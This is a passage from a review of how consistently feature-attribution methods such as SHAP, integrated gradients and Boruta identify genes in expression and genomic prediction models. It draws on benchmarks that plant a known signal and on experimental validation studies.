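Bensmail found large differences between models of the same kind, the 10,000 L2-penalised logistic regressions whose averaged reports omitted the gene HMGCS2. The task was to separate 9,186 tumours from 727 normal samples using the 1,000 most variable genes. For each of 100 divisions of the patients into training and test sets, Bensmail fitted 100 models that differed only in C, a setting that ran from 0.001 to 1,000, with lower values giving a stronger penalty. Each model has a single best solution, and the models within a division shared the same training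 patients, so neither chance nor the choice of patients could explain the differences between them.

Models from the two ends were almost equally accurate and gave the same prediction for 99% of patients, but their top genes were much less alike. HMGCS2 was often in the top 50 only at the strongly penalised end, while CCK was in the top 50 in 2 of the 100 divisions at that end and in 87 at the other. The top genes changed gradually between the ends, and much of the change fell within the range of C that common software searches by default.

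Each of Bensmail's simulated reports averaged the scores from 100 models, using ten divisions of the patients and a hyperparameter grid of ten C values. Moving the centre of the grid changed which genes reached the report. Eleven genes were specific to the most strongly penalised models and four to the weakly penalised ones. The table gives the average share of each group that reached the report.

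| Centre of the grid (C) | Genes specific to strong penalties | Genes specific to weak penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 16% | 100% |

With a typical grid from 0.01 to 10, 41 of the 50 genes in the averaged list also appeared in the list from the most similar model, but that model was usually far from the centre of the grid. The other genes came from models elsewhere in the grid. In 43 of 50 simulated reports, the averaged list combined more of the genes typical of both ends of the grid than any of the 100 models used to make it, so it described a mixture of genes that nobody had fitted or tested.

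The choice of grid could affect laboratory work. Bensmail simulated researchers who removed 25 genes shared by all the models, treating them as already known, and picked the next ten for follow-up. The picks from grids centred on 0.01 and on 10 had only 2.4 genes in common on average, although the models' accuracy differed by 0.06 points.

These simulations averaged signed scores, which can cancel out, so averaging absolute scores, as many SHAP users do, might preserve more genes. The two ends are also not quite equivalent, because the strongly penalised models were more accurate in 96 of 100 divisions and their distinctive genes looked like better general markers of cancer. Ten of their twelve most distinctive genes differed between tumour and normal tissue in the same direction at a majority of the 30 collection sites, compared with five of twelve at the other end.

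The way the L2 penalty sets gene weights may explain the contrast, though Bensmail does not establish a cause. Under a very strong penalty, a gene's weight is roughly proportional to its own association with the outcome, regardless of the other genes, while under a weak one it depends more on how much information the gene adds once the others are known. Moving along the grid would then also change what the weights measure.

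Bensmail tested whether correlation between genes was causing the explanations to differ. In simulated data with two copies of one signal, the share of the attribution assigned to the first copy ranged from 5% to 98% across runs. When the real expression data were compressed into 50 or 100 uncorrelated components, the models' explanations became nearly identical, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that correlation is the cause but does not prove it, since compression also discards information. Gradient-boosted trees were more consistent. Their explanations were largely similar across random seeds and included most of the genes typical of the strongly penalised regressions. Bensmail has applied for patents on the method used to make these comparisons.

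### Pathways that were there before the model

Researchers often test whether the genes on a list belong to known pathways more often than chance would predict. In Bensmail's data, the 1,000 genes chosen for their variability were already enriched for 184 annotation terms compared with the whole genome, before any model was trained. They included 110 genes for parts of antibodies, because the amount of immune tissue varies so much between samples. A top-50 list drawn from these genes could therefore look rich in immune pathways whatever the model had learned.

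When Bensmail tested the lists against the 1,000 genes instead, only one of 200 lists had a significant term. The test detected a planted group of 30 related genes but missed a group of eight, so it may also have missed smaller differences between the pathways.

### Refitting a published workflow

Bensmail also rebuilt a published analysis by Lewis and Kemp, who had predicted resistance to radiation in 915 tumours from the expression of more than 22,000 genes. Bensmail ran the rebuilt workflow on 20 random resamples of the patients. The resulting 20 models ranked a resistant tumour above a sensitive one 81% of the time on average, compared with 85% in the original study. Any two of these models shared only about nine of their top 50 genes.

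This time Bensmail averaged absolute SHAP scores. The closest model had 23 of the 50 genes on the averaged list in its own top 50, and a typical gene on the list appeared in the top 50 of about seven models. No gene made the top 50 in all 20 models. A second version of the data, processed independently, gave similar results.

The disagreement came from differences between the models, not between the patients. The top-50 lists from one model shared about 47 genes across two separate groups of 40 patients, while the lists from two models shared about 10 for the same 40 patients. But each model was trained on a different sample, so some of the disagreement is probably sampling error, as in the study by Ein-Dor and colleagues. The averaged list is Bensmail's reconstruction, and the published list could be more or less stable.

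### Retraining the same network

Neural networks can differ even when they train on identical data. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) studied networks that identified influenza infection in lung cells from combined measurements of proteins, lipids and metabolites (small molecules such as sugars). They used two datasets, one with 60 samples and one with 120. They trained each network ten times from different random starting weights and computed SHAP scores with DeepExplainer, which is based on DeepLIFT.

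Metabolites with the best average ranks were usually near the top but fell to the middle in some runs. Others ranked low in most runs but occasionally high, so a researcher who trained the network once might have reported them as important.

Adding as many as 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data also disturbed the ranking of the real metabolites. Resizing the network's layers to compensate did not reliably help. In one design, resizing stabilised the ranking but reduced accuracy, and in a larger design the ranking was more stable without it. Yet on the harder task, a simple classifier using only the top 10% of features performed about as well as the original networks.

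Claborne and colleagues suspect that the networks fit accidental patterns in the noise, which is easy with so few samples. Their study does not isolate the effect of redundancy, and rankings might be unstable even without it. They recommend training a network several times and checking how each feature's rank varies.

### Keeping the genes that recur

A common remedy is stability selection, in which the researcher runs a method such as the lasso on many random subsets of the samples and keeps the features it selects in, say, at least 70% of them. This removes many chance findings but works poorly with redundant genes. If ten genes are interchangeable and the lasso picks one at random each time, each is selected in about 10% of the subsets and all ten miss the cutoff, while a weaker gene with no substitutes can pass.

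In *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), Faletto and Bien prove that such "vote-splitting" can cause highly correlated features to rank below features with a weaker signal. This is similar to dilution, except that the features split votes instead of credit. Faletto and Bien therefore count votes for clusters of correlated features. However, the researcher has to define the clusters beforehand, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that the method's performance and the meaning of its result depend on them. That paper instead develops continuous measures of similarity, so that selecting a near-copy of a feature need not count as complete disagreement.

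Bensmail tried a simpler version, keeping genes that recurred in the top 50 of many models. At a cutoff of 30%, this recovered 46% of the genes specific to strong penalties, compared with 36% for an averaged list of the same length. At 70%, it recovered none of them. In the rebuilt radiation study, a 70% cutoff left four genes and a 90% cutoff usually left none. An empty list could mean that no gene matters or that selections were spread across many genes.

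*The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* (Haury, Gestraud and Vert, 2011) compared methods on breast cancer data and found that combining selections from many runs generally brought no benefit, while a simple *t*-test did well. In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* (2026), ranking genes by how much their expression varied gave perfectly consistent results. But that ranking ignores the outcome, so its consistency is not evidence that the genes are related to the disease.

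### Reporting a range

Another approach is to report how important a gene is across all good models. The set of good models, often called the Rashomon set, contains every model of a given type whose error is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Here *L* is the error and *f*\* is the best model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the smallest and largest importance that a feature has within this set. According to Bensmail's review, later methods estimate the whole distribution of importance, or keep only the feature comparisons that hold in every good model.

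The earlier two-gene example shows what a range can reveal. Let the weights on the two genes be *a* and *b*, with no requirement that they add up to 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the error above the minimum is

0.95(a + b − 1)² + 0.05(a − b)²

With a tolerance of 0.05, either weight can be anywhere from about 0 to 1, but their sum must stay between 0.77 and 1.23. The data determine the pair's importance quite precisely but provide almost no information about how to divide it between the two genes. A reader who saw only the two individual ranges might conclude that neither gene is needed, so a report should give a range for the group as well as for each member.

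The result depends on the tolerance and the type of model. For complex models, researchers cannot examine every member of the set, so the true range may be wider than the one they find.

### Sets of interchangeable variables

Geneticists deal with an extreme form of redundancy because neighbouring DNA variants are usually inherited together. Dozens of variants may be associated with a disease almost equally strongly when only one affects it. The search for that one is called fine-mapping. SuSiE, a method that Gao Wang and colleagues published in 2020, treats the outcome as the sum of a few effects, each of which acts through exactly one variable. For each effect, it estimates the probability that each variable is responsible, then reports a credible set, the smallest group of variables whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level, such as 95%.

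Suppose an outcome depends on genes A and B, and A′ is a perfect copy of A. Given enough data, SuSiE would report two credible sets, {A, A′} and {B}, with a probability of 0.5 each for A and A′. A minimal list of A and B would leave out A′, while a complete list of all three would not show that A and A′ are substitutes. The credible sets show that the outcome depends on B and on either A or A′, which is as much as the data can support.

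Gene expression fits SuSiE's assumptions less well. If an unmeasured regulator shifts the expression of 200 genes, no single gene is the responsible variable. Each gene is a noisy measurement of the regulator, and several together predict better than any one of them, so SuSiE may split one biological cause into several effects. With more data, each credible set may also shrink to the gene with the cleanest signal, which would bring back the short list that critics object to. Causal interpretation is also harder because a disease can change the expression of thousands of genes, whereas it does not alter inherited DNA variants. A credible set may therefore contain only genes that respond to the disease.

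## How much of a distributed signal do the methods recover when the answer is known?

Comparing gene lists can show that they disagree, but not which genes matter. Researchers therefore plant a known signal in simulated or partly simulated data and measure how much of it an explanation recovers. Attribution methods recover nearly all of a simple signal when the features are independent, but much less when the features are as correlated as genes are. Integrated gradients does better on signals spread over a pathway than a method that searches for a small sufficient set of features. These results depend heavily on how researchers define success, because benchmarks can disagree about whether selecting the same gene is correct.

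### Two reasons for a missed gene

Suppose a simulated disease depends only on gene A, but a lasso model has kept its near-copy A′ instead. An explanation that gives A′ all the credit is faithful to the model, but its recall, the share of the disease's true genes it recovers, is zero. An explanation that credits A would have perfect recall but would misdescribe the model, which doesn't use A.

A planted gene can therefore be missing from an explanation either because the model never used it or because the attribution method didn't detect its use. Recall tests require a known answer, and a poor result doesn't show which of these happened. Faithfulness tests need no known answer because they change a model's inputs and measure the effect on its output. In the simulation with 40 causal genes and a lasso, for example, observational Shapley values had the better recall even though they assigned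 importance to genes that the model didn't use.

### Ten true features among a hundred

Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, measured recall on 240 datasets. Each had 100 features, of which about ten determined the outcome. The features came in three kinds:

- independent features, with 1,000 samples
- features that included ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.99 within each group, also with 1,000 samples
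- real expression levels of randomly chosen genes in 223 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia

The team combined each kind with four rules for calculating the outcome, ranging from a weighted sum to a rule in which a pair of features counts only if the first is above zero and the second is below it. They generated 20 datasets for each of the 12 combinations.

They ranked the features in five ways. Three were linear: correlation with the outcome, elastic net coefficients, and recursive feature elimination. The other two used SAGE values, one with gradient-boosted trees and the other with neural networks. SAGE values are Shapley values that divide the reduction in a model's test error among the features, rather than dividing a single prediction.

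To score a ranking, Janizek and colleagues went down the list and plotted how many true features they had found at each point. With ten true features among 100, the area under this curve is 950 for a perfect ranking and 500 on average for a random one. They rescaled it:

AUFDC = (area − 500) / 450

The area under the feature discovery curve, or AUFDC, is therefore 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

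All five methods scored 1 when the features were independent and the outcome was a weighted sum. When the outcome was nonlinear, the trees and neural networks clearly beat the linear methods. But as the correlation between features rose to the level found in the leukaemia data, all five tended to do poorly, and their scores varied widely between datasets. Janizek (2022), in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, calls these conditions "representative of typical biological applications".

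Part of the fall occurs because the benchmark counts only the exact features in the formula as correct. Suppose the ten true features belong to ten different groups of five near-copies, and a method ranks all 50 members of those groups above everything else, in random order. The method has found every signal and no noise, yet its area is only about 750 and its AUFDC about 0.56, because each near-copy of a true feature counts as an error. This standard is right for finding causes but poor for finding every gene that carries the signal.

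The benchmark also tested whether researchers could simply choose the most accurate model to explain. On two sets of correlated data, the team trained 20 models of each of three types. Across all 60, models with lower test error tended to be better at feature discovery, with correlations of −0.77 and −0.82. Within a single type, the relationship was not significant. Twenty models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but on this evidence accuracy helps in choosing a type of model, not in choosing among models of the same type.

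### Why averaging models sharpened the explanation

Janizek and colleagues then trained 20 models on random resamples of the data, averaged their predictions, and explained the average, an approach they called EXPRESS. On the leukaemia data with nonlinear outcomes, where the first results had been worst, these ensembles found significantly more of the true features than single models did, and their scores varied less.

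The ensembles' explanations were also sparser, as measured by the Gini index, and tended to put more weight on a small set of important features. Janizek and colleagues explain that accidental correlations differ between training runs and cancel out, while the true signal remains.

This is evidence against a simple preference for dense explanations. Single models had given some credit to features with no effect on the outcome, and removing it made the explanations shorter and more accurate. But the planted signal was sparse. If ten of 100 features matter equally, a perfect explanation has a Gini index of 0.9, so an explanation that improves will usually become more concentrated. The true features in the leukaemia data were also randomly selected genes, not a co-regulated program. If the researchers had planted a signal in 50 co-regulated genes, a more concentrated explanation might have been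 worse.

Bensmail's finding that averaged reports lost the gene HMGCS2 does not contradict this result. Bensmail averaged the attributions of models with very different penalties, whereas Janizek and colleagues averaged the predictions of similarly trained models before explaining them. Bensmail also had no known answer to check against, so HMGCS2 was typical of some models but not necessarily correct.

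### Twenty causal genes or five hundred

In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated 26,000 genes, which is closer to the size of a real expression matrix. They made 20, 100 or 500 of the genes causal and measured what share of these appeared near the top of each method's ranking. The methods included DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP (which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients), LIME, the lasso, and three embedded selectors, which choose features while the network trains.

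With 1,000 samples and 20 causal genes, the charts show that the best recall was above 50% within the top 2% of the ranking (520 genes). With 500 causal genes, no method reached 40%, even within the top 10%. With 5,000 samples, average recall within the top 2% was still below 50% for every method, however many genes were causal.

The length of the list also limits recall. Even a perfect method that reports 50 genes can recover at most 10% of 500 causal ones. Low recall on a short list is therefore no evidence against the underlying scores, which may rank the other 450 causal genes just below the cutoff.

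Two embedded selectors, GRACES and EAR-FS, did best overall, although GRACES required much more computation. The lasso and other classical methods were competitive when the signal was sparse and nearly linear. Meng and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and similar methods are more useful for interpreting and checking a model than for selecting genes. This fits the design of these methods, which explain whatever the network has learned, including its mistakes.

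### Pathways planted in simulated tumours

Bontonou and colleagues put the known signal in pathways instead of scattered genes. They simulated 9,900 samples of 15,000 genes, divided into 33 classes, to resemble their tumour data. Each class over-expressed 37 pathways of about ten genes, or roughly 370 genes in total. To generate the samples, they adapted a statistical model of text in which a document is a mixture of topics and each topic favours certain words. In their version, a sample is a mixture of pathways. For every RNA copy in the sample, the program picks a pathway and then one of that pathway's genes, so expression levels within a pathway rise and fall together.

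The researchers trained classifiers, scored the genes with integrated gradients, and counted how many of the top 370 genes for a sample belonged to the pathways planted for its class. With logistic regression, 266 of them (72%) did, compared with about 2.5% for a random list. In a second dataset, where pathways could share genes as real ones do, the figure fell to 43%. A neural network did only slightly better, with 76% and 45%. All of these classifiers were at least 99.5% accurate.

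The drop in the second dataset may come from the data rather than from integrated gradients. A gene that belongs to several pathways can be over-expressed in several classes, which makes it less useful for telling them apart. A good classifier could give it little weight, and a faithful explanation would then leave it out.

Bontonou and colleagues also measured faithfulness on the same simulated samples. They replaced genes with their average values, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked how far the predicted probability of the correct class fell. They summarised this as the area under a curve, with a maximum of 1. For the logistic regression on the first dataset, the area was 0.9905. If the prediction collapsed all at once, it did so after the top 0.95% of genes, or 142, were masked. Masking the lowest-scoring genes first gave an area of 0.0007, so by the same reasoning about ten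 genes were enough to preserve the prediction.

The planted signal involved 370 genes, but removing 142 destroyed the prediction and about ten could sustain it. A ten-gene explanation would have been sufficient for the model while including less than 3% of the planted genes. The real tumours were even more redundant, since 817 genes had to be removed to damage a prediction.

Bontonou and colleagues then spread each gene's score over the genes correlated with it. Suppose five genes in a pathway correlate almost perfectly with each other and with nothing else, and their scores are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0. After spreading, each gene scores 0.6. The gene that scored 0 now ranks with the others, above an unrelated gene that keeps its score of 0.3. When genes were ranked by their spread scores, between 96% and 100% of the top genes belonged to the planted pathways, in both datasets and for both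 kinds of classifier.

This is why they recommend explanations at a scale between the gene and the cell. Integrated gradients found the right pathways, even though it often missed individual genes within them. Spreading the scores improves recall but makes them somewhat less faithful to the model. In the example, the fifth gene gets as much credit as the rest, although its original score indicated that the model did not rely on it. The researchers also point out that the improvement is unsurprising, because they designed the genes within a pathway to be strongly correlated. In real tissue, the same procedure could pass credit to genes that merely mark a cell type.

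### Single drivers, hubs, pathways and cascades

The shape of the signal also affects which method does best. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, tested four explainers on graph neural networks, in which each gene is a node and takes in information from the nodes linked to it. They planted four kinds of signal in small graphs:

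- a single driver, one node out of eight
- a hub, meaning a central node and its direct neighbours, in a graph of ten nodes
- a pathway of five connected nodes out of 12, all active together
- a cascade of five nodes out of 12, with a signal that grows along the chain

The explainers were integrated gradients, saliency (the gradient of the output with respect to each input), GNNExplainer, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Like DeepLIFT, LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer and keeps the total credit constant. The networks classified every test graph correctly. Higgins and colleagues measured the share of total absolute attribution that each explainer assigned to the planted nodes.

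| Signal | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single driver | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Hub | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Pathway | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Cascade | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The graphs are so small that an explainer giving all 12 nodes equal credit would assign 0.42 of the credit to a five-node pathway. On pathways and cascades, saliency and GNNExplainer were only slightly better than an even split, while integrated gradients and LRP were much better.

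For a single driver, the order of the methods reverses if the measure is how often they rank the right node first. Saliency ranked it first in every test graph, GNNExplainer in 90% of them, and integrated gradients and LRP in only 70% each. Higgins and colleagues suggest that saliency suits sparse signals because it measures sensitivity to one input at a time. However, integrated gradients and LRP still gave the driver a much larger share of the attribution. A researcher who will test only one gene might therefore prefer saliency, while one who wants to know how much of the explanation to believe would prefer integrated gradients or LRP.

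Higgins and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's low share on pathways to its preference for compact explanations, but compactness would not lower the share. If GNNExplainer had given all its credit to one pathway node and none to the other 11, its share would have been 1. It ranked a pathway node first in every graph, but its share of 0.50 means that half the credit went to nodes outside the pathway, so the method was neither compact nor complete. Throughout the table, a high share shows that little credit went to unplanted nodes, but not that every planted node received some.

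The results also varied between experiments. When Higgins and colleagues compared versions of LRP on the same four signals in a second experiment, the version in the table assigned 0.89 to pathway nodes, up from 0.72 in the first. For the single driver it assigned 0.16, down from 0.65, a drop as large as the gap between the best and worst explainers in the first experiment. The network for the single-driver task was right only 80% of the time in the second experiment, so the poor explanation may reflect a poor model.

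### Variants planted in real genotypes

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) used DNA variants instead of gene expression, which gave them far more samples. They trained neural networks to predict height from more than half a million variants in about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. For the recall test, they added 400 artificial variants, each weakly linked to height.

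A person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant. For 100 of the planted variants, each copy had the same effect (additive). For another 100, one copy had the same effect as two (dominant), and for a third 100, the variant affected only people with two copies (recessive). The last 100 formed 50 pairs, and the two variants in each pair were linked to height only in combination. The table gives the share of each group that ranked in the top 1% of all variants. It includes results from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which tests each variant separately with a linear model.

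| Method | Additive | Dominant | Recessive | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| DeepLIFT with smoothing | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| GWAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP performed almost identically to DeepLIFT. Smoothing adds random noise to the inputs many times and averages the resulting scores. Reynolds and Pan attribute its benefit to removing noise from the gradients, but the choice of reference probably contributed. They used the most common genotype as the reference, and DeepLIFT gives a variant a score of zero in anyone who matches the reference. Only 10% to 14% of people carried a planted dominant variant, so most of its scores would have been zero and its average low. Adding noise moves everyone slightly away from the reference. Saliency does not depend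 on the distance from a reference, which may be why smoothing hardly changed its results.

Saliency performed best overall in this study, although it was among the weakest methods on pathways in the experiments by Higgins and colleagues. The two studies planted very different signals. Reynolds and Pan spread theirs across hundreds of variants, but it was not redundant, because they generated each variant separately from people's heights. Each variant correlated with height at no more than 0.07, so any two planted variants would correlate with each other at no more than about 0.005. Perfect recall of additive variants therefore shows that attribution can find many weak effects in a very large sample, but it is weak evidence of how well attribution would work on co-regulated genes. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their planted variants may not reflect the correlations between neighbouring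 variants in real DNA.

They also estimated precision, the share of top-ranked variants that are really associated with height. They trained a network on the real variants together with an equal number of decoys, which were real variants shuffled among participants. Since a decoy has no link to height, the number of decoys near the top indicates how many unrelated real variants are probably there too:

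precision = 1 − (decoys in the top group) / (real variants in the top group)

In the top 1%, precision was 0.92 for saliency, 0.77 for DeepLIFT and 0.85 for DeepLIFT with smoothing. In the top 20%, it fell to 0.36, 0.24 and 0.33. A longer list therefore recovers more of the signal but contains a much larger proportion of noise.

This definition of success is more generous than the one Janizek and colleagues used. A real variant that has no effect on height but usually accompanies one that does tends to rank above the decoys, so it counts as correct here but would be an error in the feature discovery curve.

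### Known disease genes as a substitute

With real expression data, researchers can't know the full answer, so they sometimes check explanations against genes that earlier research has linked to the disease. Higgins and colleagues trained a graph network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue and examined the well-known cancer genes TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. For each, they compared the average attribution of the gene and its direct neighbours in a protein network with the average for all other genes.

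Integrated gradients did best by this measure. It scored genes in the MYC neighbourhood 11.2 times as high on average as genes outside it, compared with 2.2 times for saliency. But the scores were uneven. Given a random gene from inside the neighbourhood and another from outside, integrated gradients ranks the inside gene higher only 26% of the time, compared with 56% for saliency. Both results for integrated gradients can be true if a few of the 2,024 genes in the neighbourhood have very high scores and most have very low ones, so the high ratio is not evidence that the method recovered the neighbourhood as a whole.

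Integrated gradients also gave each of the four cancer genes a score of zero. Higgins and colleagues see this as part of a pattern in which the signal lies around a hub instead of in it, and they use the pattern to search for new hubs. The zero scores could also have come from missing readings, if those were stored as zeros and the baseline was zero. Saliency, which uses no baseline, gave TP53 and ESR1 high scores.

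Drugs with known targets provide a slightly better check. Janizek and colleagues applied EXPRESS to tumour samples from 285 leukaemia patients to predict which pairs of drugs work better together than separately. For pairs that included venetoclax, which blocks the protein BCL-2, the important genes included the one that encodes BCL-2. The genes that mattered across many drug pairs were harder to verify. The team cited earlier studies linking several of them to leukaemia or blood development, but did not report how many randomly chosen genes would have passed the same test.

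## Which uses need a short gene list and which a complete one?

A diagnostic test needs a short list of genes, while a search for mechanisms needs a complete one. An audit of a model needs every gene the model uses. A search for drug targets needs causes, which a list of correlated genes can't identify, however long it is. To find causes, researchers have to change a gene or protein and see what happens, or already know which genes regulate which.

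### Diagnostic panels

Each gene on a diagnostic panel makes the test more expensive and adds a measurement that can go wrong. If genes A and A′ carry the same information, a panel rarely needs both, so minimal-optimal selection suits this use. A little redundancy can still help, because the average of two noisy readings is more reliable than either one.

The 70-gene breast cancer signature from van 't Veer's team became MammaPrint, a commercial test that helps doctors decide whether a patient can safely avoid chemotherapy. Other sets of 70 genes from the same data predicted outcome about as well, which is a good reason not to read the list as an explanation of why tumours spread. This doesn't count against the test, because a doctor needs only one panel that works.

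A short panel that predicts well shows only that its features are enough for prediction. *B.R.E.A.S.T. Breast canceR Enhanced AI-Supported Therapy* (2026) ranks proteins by how well they predict breast cancer patients' response to treatment, averaging their importance across 13 algorithms. Models that used only the 30 highest-ranked protein features still predicted well in two groups of patients. The study concludes that this short signature "captures core molecular determinants of outcome", but the models' performance doesn't establish that.

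### How Boruta looks for every relevant gene

A biologist looking for a mechanism wants A′ on the list too, since it may be the transcription factor that controls A. Boruta looks for such genes by comparing real genes with shuffled ones. *Statistical and Machine Learning Link Selection Methods for Brain Functional Networks* describes the procedure, which for gene expression runs as follows:

1. Copy every gene's column of measurements and shuffle each copy among the samples. These "shadow" genes have realistic values but no link to the outcome.
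2. Train a random forest on the real and shadow genes together, and calculate how important each one is to the forest.
3. Find the most important shadow gene. Every real gene that beats it scores a hit.
4. Make new shadow genes and repeat, counting each real gene's hits.
5. Keep the genes with significantly more hits than chance would give and reject those with significantly fewer. Any that remain undecided when the rounds run out are "tentative".

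"Chance" here means a coin toss, so the expected number of hits over *N* rounds is *N*/2, as *Development of a diagnostic predictive model for determining child stunting in Malawi* explains. In 100 rounds that is 50, and for a single gene 59 hits would be significant at the usual 5% level. Boruta tests many genes at once, so it needs a stricter threshold. A simple correction for 20,000 genes would raise the threshold to 73 hits.

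The coin toss is a demanding standard because a useless gene would beat the best of thousands of shadow genes far less than half the time. A gene that passes is unlikely to be noise, but Boruta can reject a gene that carries a little real information. Dilution makes this worse, since correlated genes share importance within the forest and may all fall below the best shadow gene. Random forests partly compensate by considering only a random selection of genes at each branch of a tree, so A′ can be useful where A is not available, but an "all-relevant" list may still be incomplete.

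Researchers do not always choose the method that fits their goal. *Transcriptional immune suppression and up-regulation of double-stranded DNA damage and repair repertoires* used Boruta to find "a minimal set of genes" that predicts whether a tumour contains loops of DNA outside its chromosomes. Boruta is not designed to find a minimal set, so the list probably includes genes that are unnecessary for prediction once the others are included. These extra genes are useful for studying the biology of the tumours, but a laboratory designing a test from the list might measure many more genes than it needs.

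### Auditing a model

An auditor wants to know whether a model makes its predictions for good reasons, so the explanation has to be true to the model.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) carried out such an audit in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large networks that researchers train on very large datasets, here of single cells, and then adapt to particular tasks. The team trained linear classifiers on the outputs of two model families, scGPT and Cell2Sentence, to identify types of blood and brain cells. They then used LRP, a relative of DeepLIFT, to trace each prediction back to the genes.

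The known marker genes of each cell type ranked much higher by relevance than by expression level. When the models had to distinguish 22 subtypes of blood cell, the markers also ranked higher in correct predictions than in incorrect ones. The models were therefore using sensible evidence, and they tended to make mistakes when they relied on it less.

The audit also found a possible shortcut. Cell2Sentence represents a cell as a list of gene names, starting with the most highly expressed, and genes near the start received most of the relevance. The relevance scores don't show whether those genes are the most informative or the model gives more weight to whatever comes first.

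In another experiment, the team measured how much two shared markers helped to distinguish each of four pairs of closely related blood cells. The markers' relevance was close to zero without their interactions with other genes. With those interactions, it was often substantial, and its direction could depend on the pair. An auditor given one score per gene would not know that the markers were informative only in combination with other genes, however long the list was.

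Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes and a known regulatory network to test whether attribution could also recover which genes regulate which. They trained scGPT and a second model, STATE, to predict what happens when one gene is perturbed. Attribution helped flag poor predictions, because predictions tended to be better when a larger share of relevance went to the input identifying the perturbation. The correlation was 0.90, and 0.67 after adjustment for simple properties of the model's output.

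Attribution was much less useful for finding which genes regulate which. In one test, the researchers simulated limited knowledge of the network by taking the six genes that responded most to each perturbation and noting which of them the perturbed gene regulated directly. The attributions recovered these direct targets better than chance. But they matched the true network no better than they matched false networks in which every gene had the right number of links but the wrong partners. The attributions identified genes that respond strongly but did not distinguish direct targets from the rest.

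When scored against the complete network, relevance traced back to the perturbed gene's own expression identified direct links only modestly better than expected from the false networks. It did not show whether one gene raised or lowered the other. Some of the failure may come from what the model learned, since its average error across all genes was larger than that of a baseline that predicted the same average response for every perturbation.

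### Why drug targets need causes

A passenger gene varies with the cause of a disease but does not cause it. A drug that acts on a passenger will not help the patient, and even a complete list of predictive genes does not separate passengers from causes.

Studies often blur this distinction. *DeepDTF* (2026) describes the genes with the largest SHAP values in a model of drug response as "gene drivers" and suggests using them to plan further experiments. That is a reasonable use of the scores, but calling the genes "drivers" assumes the result of those experiments. *Use of Single‐Cell Data and scPagwas Analysis to Identify T Cell Subsets* uses the top SHAP genes from a model of kidney cancer to search a database for drugs. If those genes are passengers, the search is based on the wrong genes.

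### Checking SHAP against experiments

*Modelling transcription with explainable AI uncovers context-specific epigenetic gene regulation at promoters* (Chhatbar, Bird and Sanguinetti, 2025) compares SHAP scores with experiments that removed proteins from cells. Its models predict how much RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, sits on each gene in mouse stem cells. The inputs are the amounts of other proteins on the gene and the chemical marks on the proteins that package its DNA.

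Other teams had already altered some of these proteins so that researchers could make a cell destroy one within hours. Chhatbar and colleagues counted a gene as a protein's direct target if the gene's activity changed significantly after the cell destroyed that protein. The models' training data came only from undisturbed cells.

The first test involved RING1B, a protein that silences genes. It usually sits in the same places as another silencing protein, SUZ12, so a method could easily assign importance to the wrong one. RING1B's SHAP scores were higher at its direct targets than at other genes, and it ranked above SUZ12 at those targets. Three versions of SHAP gave this result, while linear regression coefficients did not differ clearly between targets and other genes.

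The high scores may have a simpler explanation. SHAP values tend to be large where an input is far from its average, and RING1B may just be unusually abundant at its targets. For three other proteins, Chhatbar and colleagues found that genes with high SHAP scores were more likely to be direct targets than genes with large amounts of the protein, so SHAP added information beyond the protein's abundance.

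SHAP scores did not highlight every protein that affected gene expression. DPY30 and RBBP5 help deposit a chemical mark called H3K4me3. The mark scored highly, but neither protein had notably high scores, even at genes whose expression changed when the cell lost that protein. Redundancy may be the reason, because information about the proteins adds less to a model's predictions when the model already has data on the mark.

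These models also had an easier task than most models of gene expression. Each used 3 to 11 proteins and marks, measured at two places on the gene, and was trained on thousands of genes. Nearly all the inputs were already known or suspected to affect transcription, so the task for SHAP was to identify which regulator mattered at which gene, rather than to find a few causes among 20,000 candidates. Chhatbar and colleagues say that SHAP values measure association, not causation, and recommend interpreting them alongside experiments.

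The case of AKR1C3, the drug-resistance gene, had different advantages. *A perturbation proteomics-based foundation model for virtual cell construction* reports that ProteinTalks, the model used to identify the gene as a candidate, was trained on more than 38 million protein measurements from perturbed breast cancer cells. It uses a neural differential equation to describe how protein levels change over time. The follow-up experiment used small interfering RNA, which makes a cell destroy the RNA copies of a chosen gene.

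Li and colleagues regard this as an exception to their warnings about single-gene scores, because the data were unusually rich and followed the cells' response over time. Perturbations can separate proteins that rise and fall together in undisturbed cells, since a drug may affect one before the other or affect only one. Proteins are also closer than RNA to what most drugs act on. But we cannot tell from one confirmed gene how often SHAP's nominations are right, and Li and colleagues stress that the evidence for a mechanism came from the knockdown, not from SHAP.

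### Attention as a guide to regulation

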